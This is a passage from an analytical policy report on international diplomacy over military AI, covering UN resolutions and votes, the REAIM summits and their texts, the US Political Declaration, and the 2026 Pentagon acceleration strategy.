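Delegations also disagreed about which law applies. India voted for the resolution but abstained on two paragraphs that referred to human rights law, because it holds that only humanitarian law governs armed conflict. Iran said it was too early to claim that either body of law applied fully to AI. The paragraph that opened the Geneva meeting to academics, campaigners and companies received 143 votes, the fewest of the 14 paragraphs.

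If the Assembly tried to write rules, it would probably lose some of this majority. Mexico and Egypt want firmer language on human control than the sponsors were willing to include, while India would resist the human rights language that many European states favour. The 163 votes are much better evidence of support for a UN discussion than of support for any particular limit on military AI.

### Why the United States changed its vote

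The United States voted for the first military AI resolution and against the second. The main addition to the second text was an optional three-day meeting, but a new US administration had also taken office between the votes. The US delegate told the committee that the Trump administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI".

The US delegate argued that the resolution risked leading to a global regime with centralised control over a critical technology and American forces. The delegate said that deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. The United States also rejected the references to human rights law as irrelevant. It said it was already the "gold standard" for the use of AI, having adopted the first military policy on autonomy in weapons, and would gladly discuss the subject with other countries outside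 the UN.

Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, links the vote to President Trump's goal of American dominance in AI and to the technology industry's warnings that even mild international controls would hold back advanced models. The change was part of a wider shift in US voting. Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *A New World Order Requires Bold Action*, report that the United States forced a vote that autumn on a resolution on preventing an arms race in outer space, which the committee had adopted without a vote since 2020. It was also the only country to vote against a text supporting the nuclear test ban treaty.

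The United States also objects to UN work on AI that doesn't involve its armed forces. In February 2026, it and Paraguay cast the only votes against the UN's scientific panel on civilian AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026). The wording of the military AI resolution therefore probably had little to do with the American vote, and the sponsors were unlikely to win it back by softening a paragraph.

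The meeting could not take decisions, so "centralised control" is a strange description of it. But the American delegate's claim was about where the resolution might lead, and it had some basis. The sponsors themselves called the meeting one step in a longer process, and most of the states that came to Geneva in June 2026 wanted a further step. Even a permanent UN forum on military AI, however, could only make recommendations, which the United States would be free to ignore.

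### Three days in Geneva

The exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. The resolution, as UNODA quotes it, opened them to all member and observer states, international and regional organisations, the ICRC, academics, civil society and industry. States from every part of the world attended, as did researchers and companies. Several countries stayed away, most prominently the United States.

Experts in the discussion described how armed forces already use AI. One example was the Maven Smart System, which, according to Klare, American forces had used to help identify targets in Iran during the US-Israeli air strikes of February to April 2026. Many participants argued that such systems, by speeding up decisions, increase the danger of unintended escalation and civilian deaths. The US government, which knew most about how Maven had performed, was not there to confirm or dispute this.

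Participants considered responses ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. They agreed on none of these options. Russia firmly opposed binding measures.

States agreed more about procedure. Most wanted a new universal process at the UN, Just Security reports, and many saw an open-ended working group as the obvious choice. Several added that such a group would need a narrow mandate to be useful. It could concentrate on confidence-building measures, such as notifications or information exchanges that reduce the danger of misreading another state, or on how to design responsible systems.

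China supported a new process and accused the United States, which was absent, of weak oversight of its AI companies. Just Security expects China to be cautious in practice about anything that would quickly limit its own military advantages. China's 2025 votes in the Assembly fit that expectation. It voted for talks on military AI in general but abstained on the resolution that pointed towards negotiations on a specific weapon.

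Russia voted against the resolution that created the meeting, but it attended, submitted a working paper and said that it did not object to a multilateral dialogue, provided that the dialogue worked by consensus, was inclusive and involved all the major powers. It called the REAIM summits, from which the organisers had excluded it, "destructive", and accused a narrow group of countries of trying to impose ready-made solutions on everyone else.

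### A working group or the Disarmament Commission

Russia proposed moving discussions of military AI to the UN Disarmament Commission, which includes all UN members and makes recommendations by consensus but does not negotiate treaties. Russia argued that the commission had the right membership and experience, and could agree on practical guiding principles.

Just Security suggests that Russia may have been making mischief by recommending the commission, because the United States had just prevented it from meeting formally. Earlier in 2026 the United States had opposed putting emerging technologies on the commission's agenda, so the commission could meet only informally to discuss its working methods. But Russia had already made the same proposal in November 2025, when it pointed out that the commission could hold the discussion at no extra cost, and Belarus had also favoured the commission.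 Russia seems to have had a settled preference for the commission, which became more awkward for Washington in 2026.

The proposal has some merit, since it would spare small delegations another new body. But it would also bring back the consensus rule, which is a major drawback for supporters of rules.

An open-ended working group would not automatically avoid this problem, because the Assembly would have to decide whether the group could vote. The UN's recent talks on cyber security give some idea of what to expect. A working group met from 2021 to 2025 and adopted its final report by consensus, and states then replaced it with a permanent "global mechanism". Belarus praised the result as evidence that countries can still find common ground, but Iran concluded that after 25 years of talks states still disagreed about how international law applies to cyber security.

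The United States joined the consensus on the cyber mechanism at the same meeting where it voted against the military AI draft. Just Security suggests that a promise of consensus might make both the United States and Russia more willing to join a process on military AI, and the cyber case offers some support for this. The Disarmament Commission is evidence against it, because the United States blocked the agenda there even though it could have vetoed any recommendation. Russia included consensus among its stated conditions in Geneva, but the current American administration seems to object to a UN role in AI whatever the voting rules.

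The sponsors also had to decide when to propose a working group. The First Committee would meet in October 2026, before the CCW decided the future of the GGE in November. A group proposed in October might overlap with whatever the CCW chose to do, but waiting would delay it by at least a year. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, had asked states in June to spend the intervening months considering what the Assembly should do next.

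### The "structured dialogue" of October 2026

The First Committee adopted the third military AI resolution on 30 October 2026 with 171 states in favour, eight more than in the committee's vote a year earlier. Nguyen (2026), in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, reports that the new version provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI.

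The phrase seems to describe something more organised than the "informal exchanges" of June but more modest than an open-ended working group, which at the UN usually has a chair, a mandate and a report to write. Such a dialogue would suit the sponsors' gradual approach and let them see what the GGE achieves before asking for more. The phrase still includes the word "responsible", to which Mexico, Iran and Russia had all objected in 2025.

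| Year | Autonomous weapons | Military AI as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 152 to 4, 11 abstaining | No resolution |
| 2024 | 166 to 3, 15 abstaining | 159 to 2, 5 abstaining |
| 2025 | 164 to 6, 7 abstaining | 167 to 5, 5 abstaining |
| 2026 (committee) | 163 to 5 | 171 in favour |

The figures for 2023 to 2025 are plenary votes. By 4 December 2026, the plenary had started on that year's disarmament texts. It passed one of them, a Chinese resolution on cooperation in the peaceful uses of technology, by a large majority, according to CGTN's *중국 제출 결의안, 유엔총회서 또다시 압도적 찬성 통과* (2026).

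UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, is also setting up a forum. It opened a centre on AI, peace and security in Geneva in June 2026, and that October it announced a forum on military AI for governments, companies, researchers and civil society, as well as voluntary guidelines for the defence industry. According to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do but said that the centre had received money from all five major nuclear powers, including the United States. A research institute can't negotiate on behalf of states, but the American contribution suggests that the United States objects less to UN work on military AI when it takes the form of research and voluntary advice.

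### Voting without the leading military powers

Critics say that these votes change nothing as long as the leading military powers oppose them. The United States and Russia voted against both 2025 resolutions. Ong adds that the UN treats military AI as a disarmament question, which it has traditionally handled through restrictions, and that this is unattractive to defence ministries that want to adopt AI quickly. She suggests that these ministries might achieve more at defence conferences, where like-minded ones could start with small practical projects such as testing and evaluation. She also wants governments to send defence officials to the UN alongside diplomats and lawyers, because those officials would have to apply any agreement.

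The usual reply, set out in Just Security, is that other states need not wait to create a working group, which would still be universal because the United States could join later. It could realistically do so, since it reversed its vote within a year after a change of administration, and another administration could reverse it again. Waiting for American approval would give the United States a veto that it does not have in the Assembly under the UN Charter.

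This reply convincingly defends the process's legitimacy, but it doesn't address the complaint about results. Being free to take part doesn't make an absent state's military follow a recommendation. How much the absence matters depends on what the states are trying to produce. Notifications meant to prevent two rival militaries from misreading each other are of little use if one of them doesn't take part. Shared advice on testing a system before buying it, or on checking whether its use would be lawful, could help most of the 171 governments that voted for the resolution even if the United States and Russia ignored it.

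By voting to start the work without Russia's consent, the Assembly also gave Russia a reason to take part, even though it could not make Russia accept a rule. Russia voted against the June exchanges but then brought a working paper to them, presumably to influence the discussion rather than leave it to others. It had done much the same with the secretary-general's report. The Assembly's tactic has so far failed with the United States.

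States with little military AI of their own often have no say outside the Assembly. Mexico complained in 2025 about the imbalance between countries that already use AI in their armed forces and those that do not. Defence conferences and summits of like-minded states would worsen that imbalance if their members wrote the standards and then presented them to everyone else. In the Assembly, Mexico could at least vote against individual paragraphs and put its reasons on the record, although the sponsors kept the wording it disliked.

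## The REAIM summits

At the REAIM summits, the host government drafts a text and consults others on it, and each state then decides whether to endorse it. There is no vote, and consensus isn't required. A government that dislikes the text can decline to endorse it but can't stop others from doing so. The host can therefore include more than a consensus body would accept, at the risk that fewer governments endorse the text, as happened in 2026.

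### A forum run by middle powers

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits to widen a debate that had centred on autonomous weapons in the CCW, according to RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore. Both are middle powers, states with considerable diplomatic weight but far less military power than the United States or China. The Dutch initiative grew out of a 2021 motion in which parliament called on the government to work on a treaty regulating autonomous weapons, as DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023) reports. The first summit, held in The Hague in February 2023, produced a call to action rather than a treaty, and the final text does not contain the word "weapon".

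A different country hosts each summit. South Korea held the second in Seoul in September 2024, with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom as co-hosts, according to Dawn's *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in the military*. Spain held the third in A Coruña in February 2026. Rotation gives more governments a stake in the process, but there is little continuity between summits. Some states have complained that they don't know which body to ask about earlier meetings.

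Companies and scholars attend alongside governments. In Seoul, ministers and officials from more than 90 states met at a roundtable, and other participants could choose from 47 breakout sessions, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). Korean companies demonstrated military AI in the hotel lobby, partly to promote their products. A sales exhibition is an odd addition to a conference about responsible use, but many governments value the access to industry because companies make many of the design choices that determine how a system behaves.

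Governments keep control of the final text. The A Coruña programme scheduled ministers to finalise it on the second day while everyone else attended separate sessions, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*.

The hosts decide whom to invite. They have left out Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine but have kept inviting China, even when it refused to endorse a text. A few governments have asked how the hosts make these choices. The question would not arise at the UN, where membership determines who can take part.

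### Three texts, from principles to procedures

REAIM's *Call to Action* (2023), from the Hague summit, has 25 points, in many of which the endorsers only "recognise" or "stress" something. They admit that they "do not and cannot fully comprehend" what AI will mean for armed forces. They also warn that adopting AI too late may leave a military behind, but adopting it before enough testing may cause inadvertent harm. They mainly ask states to write national strategies, share good practices and support research. Few governments had to change anything to endorse the text, which suited a first summit meant to get the subject onto the political agenda.

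REAIM's *Blueprint for Action*, agreed in Seoul in 2024, is more specific about the dangers, singling out AI in weapons, in decision-support systems for combat, and in cyber, electronic and information operations. Its endorsers affirm that responsibility can never pass to a machine and that staff should be able to understand, explain and trace a system's outputs. They also call for human control over all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. To reassure governments keen on the technology, the Blueprint adds that work on responsible AI need not hamper innovation.

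Spain wanted "concrete, practical, and realistic steps" from the third summit, according to the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Summit 2026*. The resulting document, REAIM's *Pathways to Action*, has 28 paragraphs, many of which describe tasks that a defence ministry could assign.

| Subject | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | Ensure appropriate human oversight | Keep appropriate human involvement, including measures on control over the use of force | Use decision-support software to support human judgement, not replace it |
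| Testing | Recognise that too little testing can lead to harm | Discuss measures such as rigorous testing protocols | Put testing requirements into procurement and link each system to the uses for which it was tested |
| Training | Users should understand a system's limits | Users should be able to explain and trace its outputs | Train operators in a structured phase before operational use |
| National policy | Develop strategies and principles | Establish strategies, standards and, as appropriate, legislation | Appoint a focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer |
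| Trust between states | Exchange good practices | Encourage confidence-building measures | Consider visits, joint exercises and crisis-communication arrangements |

Suppose an air force buys software that identifies hostile drones. A government following the Call to Action would acknowledge that the software might make mistakes and exchange information with other governments. Under the Pathways, it would require tests as part of the purchase and record the conditions in which the software had passed them. If the software had been tested only at a remote air base, commanders would know they had no evidence of how it performed beside a civilian airport. The air force would also keep logs so that investigators could reconstruct an accident.

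The Pathways are voluntary. They invite states to "consider" risk assessments and to "encourage" the appointment of a responsible official, and any exchange of information must be consistent with national security. Attendees at the consultations before the summit had disagreed about how detailed the text should be, since a general text is easier to sign but gives ministries less guidance.

Two commitments became weaker when the sentence on nuclear weapons and the reference to human control over the use of force disappeared. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Background* credits the Blueprint with principles on "meaningful human control", but that phrase appears in neither the Blueprint nor the Pathways. The three texts have become much more detailed about how armed forces should manage AI, but they still don't prohibit any use of it.

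### Who endorsed each text

| Text | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, February 2023 | 57 | Yes | Yes |
| Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | 61 | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action, 5 February 2026 | 35 | No | No |
| Pathways to Action, later list | 45 | No | No |

China endorsed the first text, from The Hague, and declined the next two. The official list of endorsers from the Government of the Netherlands (2023) includes China, and *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out* (Lee, 2024), a Reuters report, also says China backed that text. A later Reuters report from A Coruña, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026), wrongly says China was not among the roughly 60 endorsers at either of the first two summits.

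The list has 57 names, including Palestine. The South Korean foreign ministry gave a total of 61 for Seoul two days after the summit closed. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies later put the totals at 58 and 63, probably because a few governments joined late.

In A Coruña, 35 of the 85 states present (41%) endorsed the Pathways on the day. Three weeks later the total was 40, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). The undated list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 names, still 16 fewer than the figure announced for Seoul.

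The group of states also changed between the Dutch and Spanish lists. Only 33 of the 57 states on the 2023 Dutch list are on Spain's. The 24 missing states include the United States, China, Poland, the three Baltic states and seven Arab states. Twelve states are on Spain's list but not the Dutch one, including Kenya, Pakistan and Ukraine. The twelve also include Austria, Ireland and Panama, which pressed for a treaty on autonomous weapons at the CCW later in 2026. Brazil, India and Israel are on neither list.

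### Why support fell

One explanation is that the new text was more demanding. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. This is plausible for states with no national policy on military AI, some of which had cited the lack of one as a reason for not endorsing even the earlier, vaguer texts. It is less convincing for Poland and the Baltic states, which belong to NATO, because the alliance has had an AI strategy since 2021. Some states that want stricter rules, such as Austria, also endorsed the Pathways.

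A detailed text also takes longer to approve because several ministries may have to clear it, so the ten states that joined after the summit may have needed more time. But the summits in The Hague and Seoul each drew about 60 endorsements almost immediately, so slow approval can't explain the whole drop.

Several attendees told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made governments hesitant to sign joint agreements. Horowitz and Kahn argue in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that governments unsure of their future relations with Washington struggle to sign principles that Washington might oppose. RSIS adds that European governments had spent the previous weeks worrying that the United States might annex Greenland.

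The list of countries that did not sign gives this explanation some support. Poland and the Baltic states depend heavily on American protection against Russia and had good reason to avoid a minor quarrel with Washington. But Canada, Denmark, Germany, Romania and the United Kingdom depend on the same alliance, and all signed. Tension between the United States and Europe also does little to explain why Malaysia or Rwanda dropped out.

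A third explanation is that neither the United States nor China endorsed the Pathways. Both attended the summit, but with much smaller delegations than in Seoul. China's refusal was probably not decisive, since the number of endorsers had risen slightly in 2024 without it. Just Security reports that China's main objection to the Blueprint was its language on nuclear weapons. China still did not endorse the Pathways, which omitted that language but expressly built on the Blueprint.

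The American position had changed much more. The United States had been one of the main supporters of the first two summits and had launched its own declaration on military AI at the first. By February 2026 it had voted against the UN resolution on the subject, and its Department of War had published an AI strategy that called for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism". An ally that endorsed the A Coruña text was therefore disagreeing, if only slightly, with Washington, which had supported the Seoul text. This makes the second and third explanations hard to separate, and together they probably account for more of the fall than the wording does.

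Some observers also blame the parallel process in the General Assembly. RSIS calls this misleading because the Netherlands and South Korea themselves sponsor the UN resolutions and intend them to complement the summits. Even so, many governments told UNIDIR that they preferred to discuss the subject at the UN, particularly when they had little money or staff for international meetings. A government that had voted for the UN resolution in December 2025 might well have seen less need to sign another text two months later.

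### Consultations in five regions

Before the second and third summits, the organisers held regional consultations with governments, and UNIDIR ran the discussions. The 2024 round took place in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi and Santiago, and online, and the 2025 round in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York. Afina attended all of the 2025 consultations and summarises them in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*.

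Each 2025 meeting included a tabletop exercise based on a fictional scenario. Participants decided what assurances they would demand before buying electronic warfare tools, swarms of surveillance drones and decision-support software, then planned how to respond to an incident. They proposed zones around protected sites where a system would not operate, switches to shut it down, and screens that show a commander the estimated harm to civilians. Buyers from poorer countries were especially concerned about liability after a sale, because without clear terms they might have no effective legal claim against a foreign supplier.

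Some participants said that the consultations had already influenced national policy. Many of Africa's strategies on military AI, and efforts to write them, date from 2024 and 2025, and participants gave the 2024 round part of the credit. It is hard to know how many of these governments would have written a strategy anyway, and the evidence comes from people who took part in the consultations.

The consultations also showed why states had not endorsed the first two texts. Several Latin American and Caribbean governments, which want to abolish nuclear weapons, objected to the Blueprint's sentence on them. Their region has a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and they feared that language about controlling the weapons would make them seem legitimate. The sentence had also put off China, which has nuclear weapons.

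Other obstacles were practical. Some delegations first saw the Blueprint at the summit itself, too late to get approval from their capitals. Hosts sometimes sent separate invitations to different ministries of one government, which then argued over who was responsible. Visas and the reliance on English also caused difficulties. A host could fix most of these problems by circulating a draft earlier and naming a permanent contact.

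Many governments that refused to endorse the Blueprint kept attending the consultations, so the number of endorsers understates how many states find REAIM useful. That number is still the best available measure of how many will publicly accept its principles.

### The Global Commission's report

The Dutch government also created a Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain at the first summit, with HCSS as its secretariat (HCSS 2024). Its members came from several disciplines and included Michael Horowitz, whose membership is relevant when weighing his case for continuing the summits. After 18 months, the commission published *Responsible by Design* in September 2025, and the Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, announced it at the UN Security Council.

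RSIS identifies three guiding principles in the report: international law applies to military AI, developers should design and test systems methodically throughout their life cycle, and the people who build and use the systems should be able to make informed decisions. The Pathways incorporate all three.

The commission's five core recommendations fared less well. By RSIS's reckoning, the Pathways reflect two of them, on basing military AI on ethics and law, and on adopting national policies that keep people responsible. They leave out the other three:

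- a legally binding agreement to keep decisions to authorise the use of nuclear weapons under human control
- a permanent mechanism for dialogue
- a central network of experts to help states build their knowledge and skills

RSIS finds the first omission unsurprising, because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they use their arsenals. It attributes the other two to the cost of running new international bodies. Its verdict on the expert network may be a little harsh, since the Pathways encourage regional centres of excellence, knowledge-sharing hubs and directories of contacts, which would do some of the same work without a central office.

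The loss of the permanent dialogue matters more to REAIM itself. States had complained that REAIM lacked institutional memory and contact between summits, and Just Security had suggested a year-round dialogue among governments, companies and experts. But the Pathways only "take note" of the commission's report, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging it without adopting its advice.

### Russia's charge and the sponsors' answer

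Russia objects to more than its own exclusion. In its June working paper, the Russian Federation (2026) accuses a narrow group of states of imposing "ready-made solutions" and argues that the summits are meant to replace real negotiations between governments. It adds that the summits' texts do not reflect the views of all interested states and cannot be a basis for future work.

In the paper, Russia also objects to the word "responsible", asking who decides whether a state's use of AI is responsible and by what criteria. It suspects that the leading countries will write standards that leave them free to act while holding back technology in countries they consider "undesirable". Russia prefers to do detailed work on military AI in the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, where it has a veto.

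The Netherlands and South Korea have answered mainly through REAIM's documents and their work at the United Nations. In the Blueprint, REAIM's endorsers said that the various initiatives should complement each other, without prejudice to discussions elsewhere. Soon after the Seoul summit, the two governments took the subject to the General Assembly, where Russia can speak and vote. In 2025 they told the United Nations that they had prepared that year's resolution through open consultations and with a core group of states from different regions. The Pathways of February 2026 also describe REAIM as a place to develop ideas that reinforce parallel efforts.

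No state has to sign the summit texts, and even states that endorse them may ignore them, so "imposed" is too strong a word. Russia also exaggerates its differences with the summits. Its paper recommends testing systems in realistic conditions, training operators and being able to switch a system off, and the first two are close to what the Pathways propose. The paper dismisses "reliability" as a subjective concept that has no place in the talks, but also lists greater reliability as one way to maintain human control.

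Russia has a better case about influence. The summits' organisers chose the word "responsible" and the broad framing before the Assembly took up the subject, and states that join a discussion late usually find it harder to change its terms. Council of Europe members make up about a quarter of the UN's membership but 31 of the 45 endorsers of the Pathways, a slightly larger share of endorsers than in 2023. Some participants in the regional consultations also saw REAIM as led by the West and worried about double standards.

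Excluding Russia makes that complaint harder to answer, because the hosts can't describe REAIM as open to all while they keep out one of the states whose military AI most worries its neighbours. The exclusion probably made the first summit easier to hold a year after the invasion of Ukraine, and Russia might never have endorsed a text anyway.

### Nairobi, April 2027

When the third summit ended, nobody had offered to host a fourth. On 19 June 2026, at a UNIDIR conference in Geneva, Kenya announced that it would host one in Nairobi on 7 and 8 April 2027, according to TechArena (2026). It will be the first REAIM summit in Africa and, the organisers say, the first in the Global South.

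Kenya co-hosted the Seoul summit, held the African consultations in 2024 and 2025, and endorsed the Pathways. Its special envoy on technology, Philip Thigo, wants to move beyond broad ethical principles, The Standard reports. The 2027 summit is meant to focus on putting responsible AI into practice through training, stronger institutions and cooperation with industry, according to CIO Africa's *Kenya To Host Global Military AI Summit In 2027*.

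This is close to what several analysts had recommended. RSIS argued that a fourth summit might need to drop outcome documents and work on practical safeguards instead. Horowitz and Kahn wanted the middle powers to use REAIM to help other states build expertise, without worrying too much about how far the United States and China take part. They also suggested that REAIM take over some of the training and assistance that the United States had organised under its declaration.

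The Pathways call for future hosts to work with industry on turning principles into guidance. Some guidance of this kind already exists in a framework of voluntary guidelines for companies that make military AI, which UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched in A Coruña and are developing with collaborators including Microsoft and Hitachi America (UNIDIR, 2026).

A summit in Nairobi should make it easier for African officials to attend and may weaken the impression that REAIM is a Western initiative. The location alone will not bring the United States or China back. Governments in the Global South generally expect to buy military AI from abroad, and during the consultations they asked for help buying it responsibly. A model contract that sets out how a supplier must test its software, and who pays if it fails, would probably be more useful to them than a fourth declaration.

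## The United States' Political Declaration

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy depended much more on a single country than REAIM does, which passes from one host government to another. American officials wrote the first draft, recruited the endorsers and organised the only plenary meeting. By the end of 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration. The US administration that took office in 2025 stopped the work, and no other government appears to have restarted it.

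### From an American draft to a shared text

Bonnie Jenkins, a US under secretary of state, announced the declaration in February 2023 at the first REAIM summit in The Hague. The draft contained twelve sets of practices, largely adapted from existing Pentagon and NATO principles, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*. No other state publicly endorsed the declaration for months.

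Javadi and Onderco (2024) write in *What does global military AI governance need?* that the announcement probably surprised the summit's organisers. They think the summit's Call to Action left out the American text partly to keep China's endorsement.

American officials briefed other governments through the autumn of 2023 and negotiated a new version, which they released that November. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp, 2024) reports that most of the changes were to single words. Some made the text slightly stronger. For example, endorsers now had to make their design methods and data sources transparent to their own defence staff, as well as auditable, and had to train users to resist automation bias.

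The largest change from the first draft was the removal of a commitment to keep humans in control of all actions critical to using nuclear weapons. The United States dropped it because several governments objected that it would legitimise the weapons, an objection some later raised to REAIM's Blueprint. The declaration gained endorsers as a result, but it no longer included the commitment that dealt with the most dangerous use of AI.

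### Ten measures

The final *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* is two pages long and has no legal force. Steene and Jenks's (2023) paragraph-by-paragraph commentary, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explains that the declaration's ten measures apply to every kind of military AI, from weapons to payroll software. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped develop the declaration, and the two wrote the commentary to promote it.

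Under the measures, states should take steps such as legal reviews to ensure that they use military AI lawfully, and senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of "high-consequence" systems, including weapons. Steene and Jenks cite as an example the Pentagon's rules, which require senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before troops receive them.

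States should also give each system explicit, well-defined uses and test it for those uses throughout its life. Suppose a navy has software that keeps learning to recognise ships from new radar data. A test before purchase would reveal little about its behaviour a year later. The navy should therefore keep checking that the software has not lost a critical safety feature, such as the ability to recognise a passenger ferry. The navy should also be able to disengage or deactivate the software if it behaves in unintended ways.

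The remaining measures cover training, care by staff, unintended bias and documentation. None of the ten prohibits a weapon, and words such as "appropriate" leave each government plenty of room to decide how much to do. The documentation has to be open to a state's own defence personnel, but not necessarily to anyone else. Endorsers also promised to publish "appropriate information" about how they were carrying out the measures, but each could choose what to publish. Outsiders therefore cannot reliably tell whether a state has changed its practice.

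### Who endorsed it

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first group of just over 30 endorsers on 1 November 2023. Within two weeks there were 46, counting the United States. The total reached 54 at the plenary in March 2024, according to the University of Maryland's *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI*, and 58 by the end of that year, according to Palayer and Bruun in the *SIPRI Yearbook 2025*. Growth had therefore slowed before the change of administration, with only four new endorsers in the last nine months of 2024.

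More than half of the endorsers were European, but not all were American allies. They included Singapore, Bahrain and Ukraine, and the U.S. State Department's (2023) list has four African states: Liberia, Libya, Malawi and Morocco. Every member of the European Union joined, including Austria and Ireland, which had not endorsed REAIM's Call to Action even though China had.

China, Russia, Iran and North Korea did not join the declaration, nor did India, Israel, Pakistan or most Arab states. Analysts told Wang of the *South China Morning Post* that China was more interested in multilateral discussions than in agreeing to limit its military options. The declaration already described American policy, so the United States, which had the most advanced military AI, had little to change, and most of its main rivals had promised nothing. Depp argued that talking only to governments that already agree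 does no more than put an existing norm in writing. He wanted the United States to concentrate on undecided states in Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia.

### The plenary and the working groups

American officials meant the declaration to start a regular exchange among governments. They planned annual conferences, each hosted by a different endorser. Between conferences, smaller groups would hold workshops and war games. They would report back to the full group, which would record the lessons and set the next year's agenda.

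The first conference took place at the University of Maryland on 19 and 20 March 2024. According to the university, 161 representatives from 60 countries attended, some of them online. Fourteen of the countries had not endorsed the declaration and attended as observers. South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands described how they were turning the principles into national policy. Pentagon staff demonstrated their Responsible AI Toolkit, a public online guide for officials who develop or buy AI systems.

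The participants set up three working groups, whose leaders and tasks appear in Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024):

| Working group | Led by | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | Well-defined uses, testing, and safeguards such as a shutdown switch |
| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | Training, documentation and care by staff |
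| Oversight | Austria | Legal reviews, supervision by senior officials and unintended bias |

The groups had about a year to work before a second conference in 2025, which did not yet have a location. Officials told Breaking Defense that the process was useful because governments could discuss military problems in private. They could not do this at REAIM, where companies and campaigners were also present. One official said the preparations also helped because each government had to work out which of its agencies was responsible for military AI.

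### What happened after 2024

Just Security reports that the process held one plenary and created the working groups, then stopped when the administration changed in 2025. In July 2026 the outlet described the American effort as suspended, despite "considerable traction among like-minded states". The declaration has no expiry date, so the endorsers' promises formally remain in place.

The other leaders of the working groups do not seem to have continued without the United States. *Canada's Views on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, which the Government of Canada sent to the UN in 2025, supports accountability, transparency and common standards among allies, but does not mention the declaration or the group that Canada had been leading. Austria kept campaigning at the UN and in the CCW for rules on autonomous weapons. When Bruun and colleagues reviewed the diplomacy of 2025,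 they found states discussing military AI as a whole in two forums, the UN and REAIM.

Some of the declaration's substance survived in REAIM. The text from A Coruña covers testing, training and national oversight in more detail than the declaration, and the regional consultations before that summit included practical exercises like those the Americans had planned. Horowitz and Kahn proposed in February 2026 that REAIM take over some of the declaration's training and assistance, which suggests that nobody had yet done so. The Nairobi summit in April 2027 may do part of this work, but companies and researchers will be present, so it will not replace the closed meetings of officials.

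### The 2026 acceleration strategy

On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, issued a strategy for becoming an "AI-first" fighting force. The strategy presents military AI as a race in which "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). The secretary of war told commanders to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning an AI system that does not behave quite as intended.

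Several of the secretary's orders pull against the measures that the United States had asked other countries to adopt:

| Subject | Political Declaration, 2023 | Department of War strategy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test systems rigorously throughout their life | Remove "blockers" in testing, evaluation and certification |
| Updates | Check that continuously updated systems keep critical safety features | Be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release |
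| Permitted uses | Give each system explicit, well-defined uses | Put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services |
| Senior officials | Oversee high-consequence systems | Track speed each month and waive requirements that slow adoption |

The two documents differ, but they do not contradict each other at every point. A contract can allow any lawful use while the army still defines and tests a particular one. The strategy keeps lawfulness as a limit, and removing a slow approval procedure does not necessarily mean testing less. But the incentives have changed, because project leaders must report how fast they deploy AI and how much people use it, and the strategy contains no comparable measure of safety.

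A new "Barrier Removal Board" can waive requirements that are not set by statute. These presumably include the senior reviews of autonomous weapons, which come from a Pentagon directive. Congress could protect such safeguards by writing them into law. A Senate panel took a step towards this in July 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for guardrails in the defence bill for 2027.

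The strategy also changes the meaning of "responsible AI", which in the declaration covered testing, training and oversight. The strategy's short passage on the term concerns models without "ideological 'tuning'" and without suppliers' restrictions on lawful military use. Russia had asked who decides what counts as responsible, and the United States defined it in two very different ways in less than three years.

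The dispute over suppliers' restrictions soon became public. Ariga, a researcher at the Japan Institute of International Affairs, recounts in *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (2026) that the AI company Anthropic refused Pentagon demands in February 2026 to remove safeguards from its models, and the government banned their use. American forces still used its model Claude in operations against Iran. Ariga warns that allies who depend on American systems and updates could end up using software that has not passed the safeguards they publicly support. Many of those allies promised to test what they use when they endorsed the declaration.

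The suspension came before the strategy, so the strategy did not cause it. Both followed from the new administration's view that international rules and slow procedures would make the United States lose its lead.

### Practical cooperation or an American bloc

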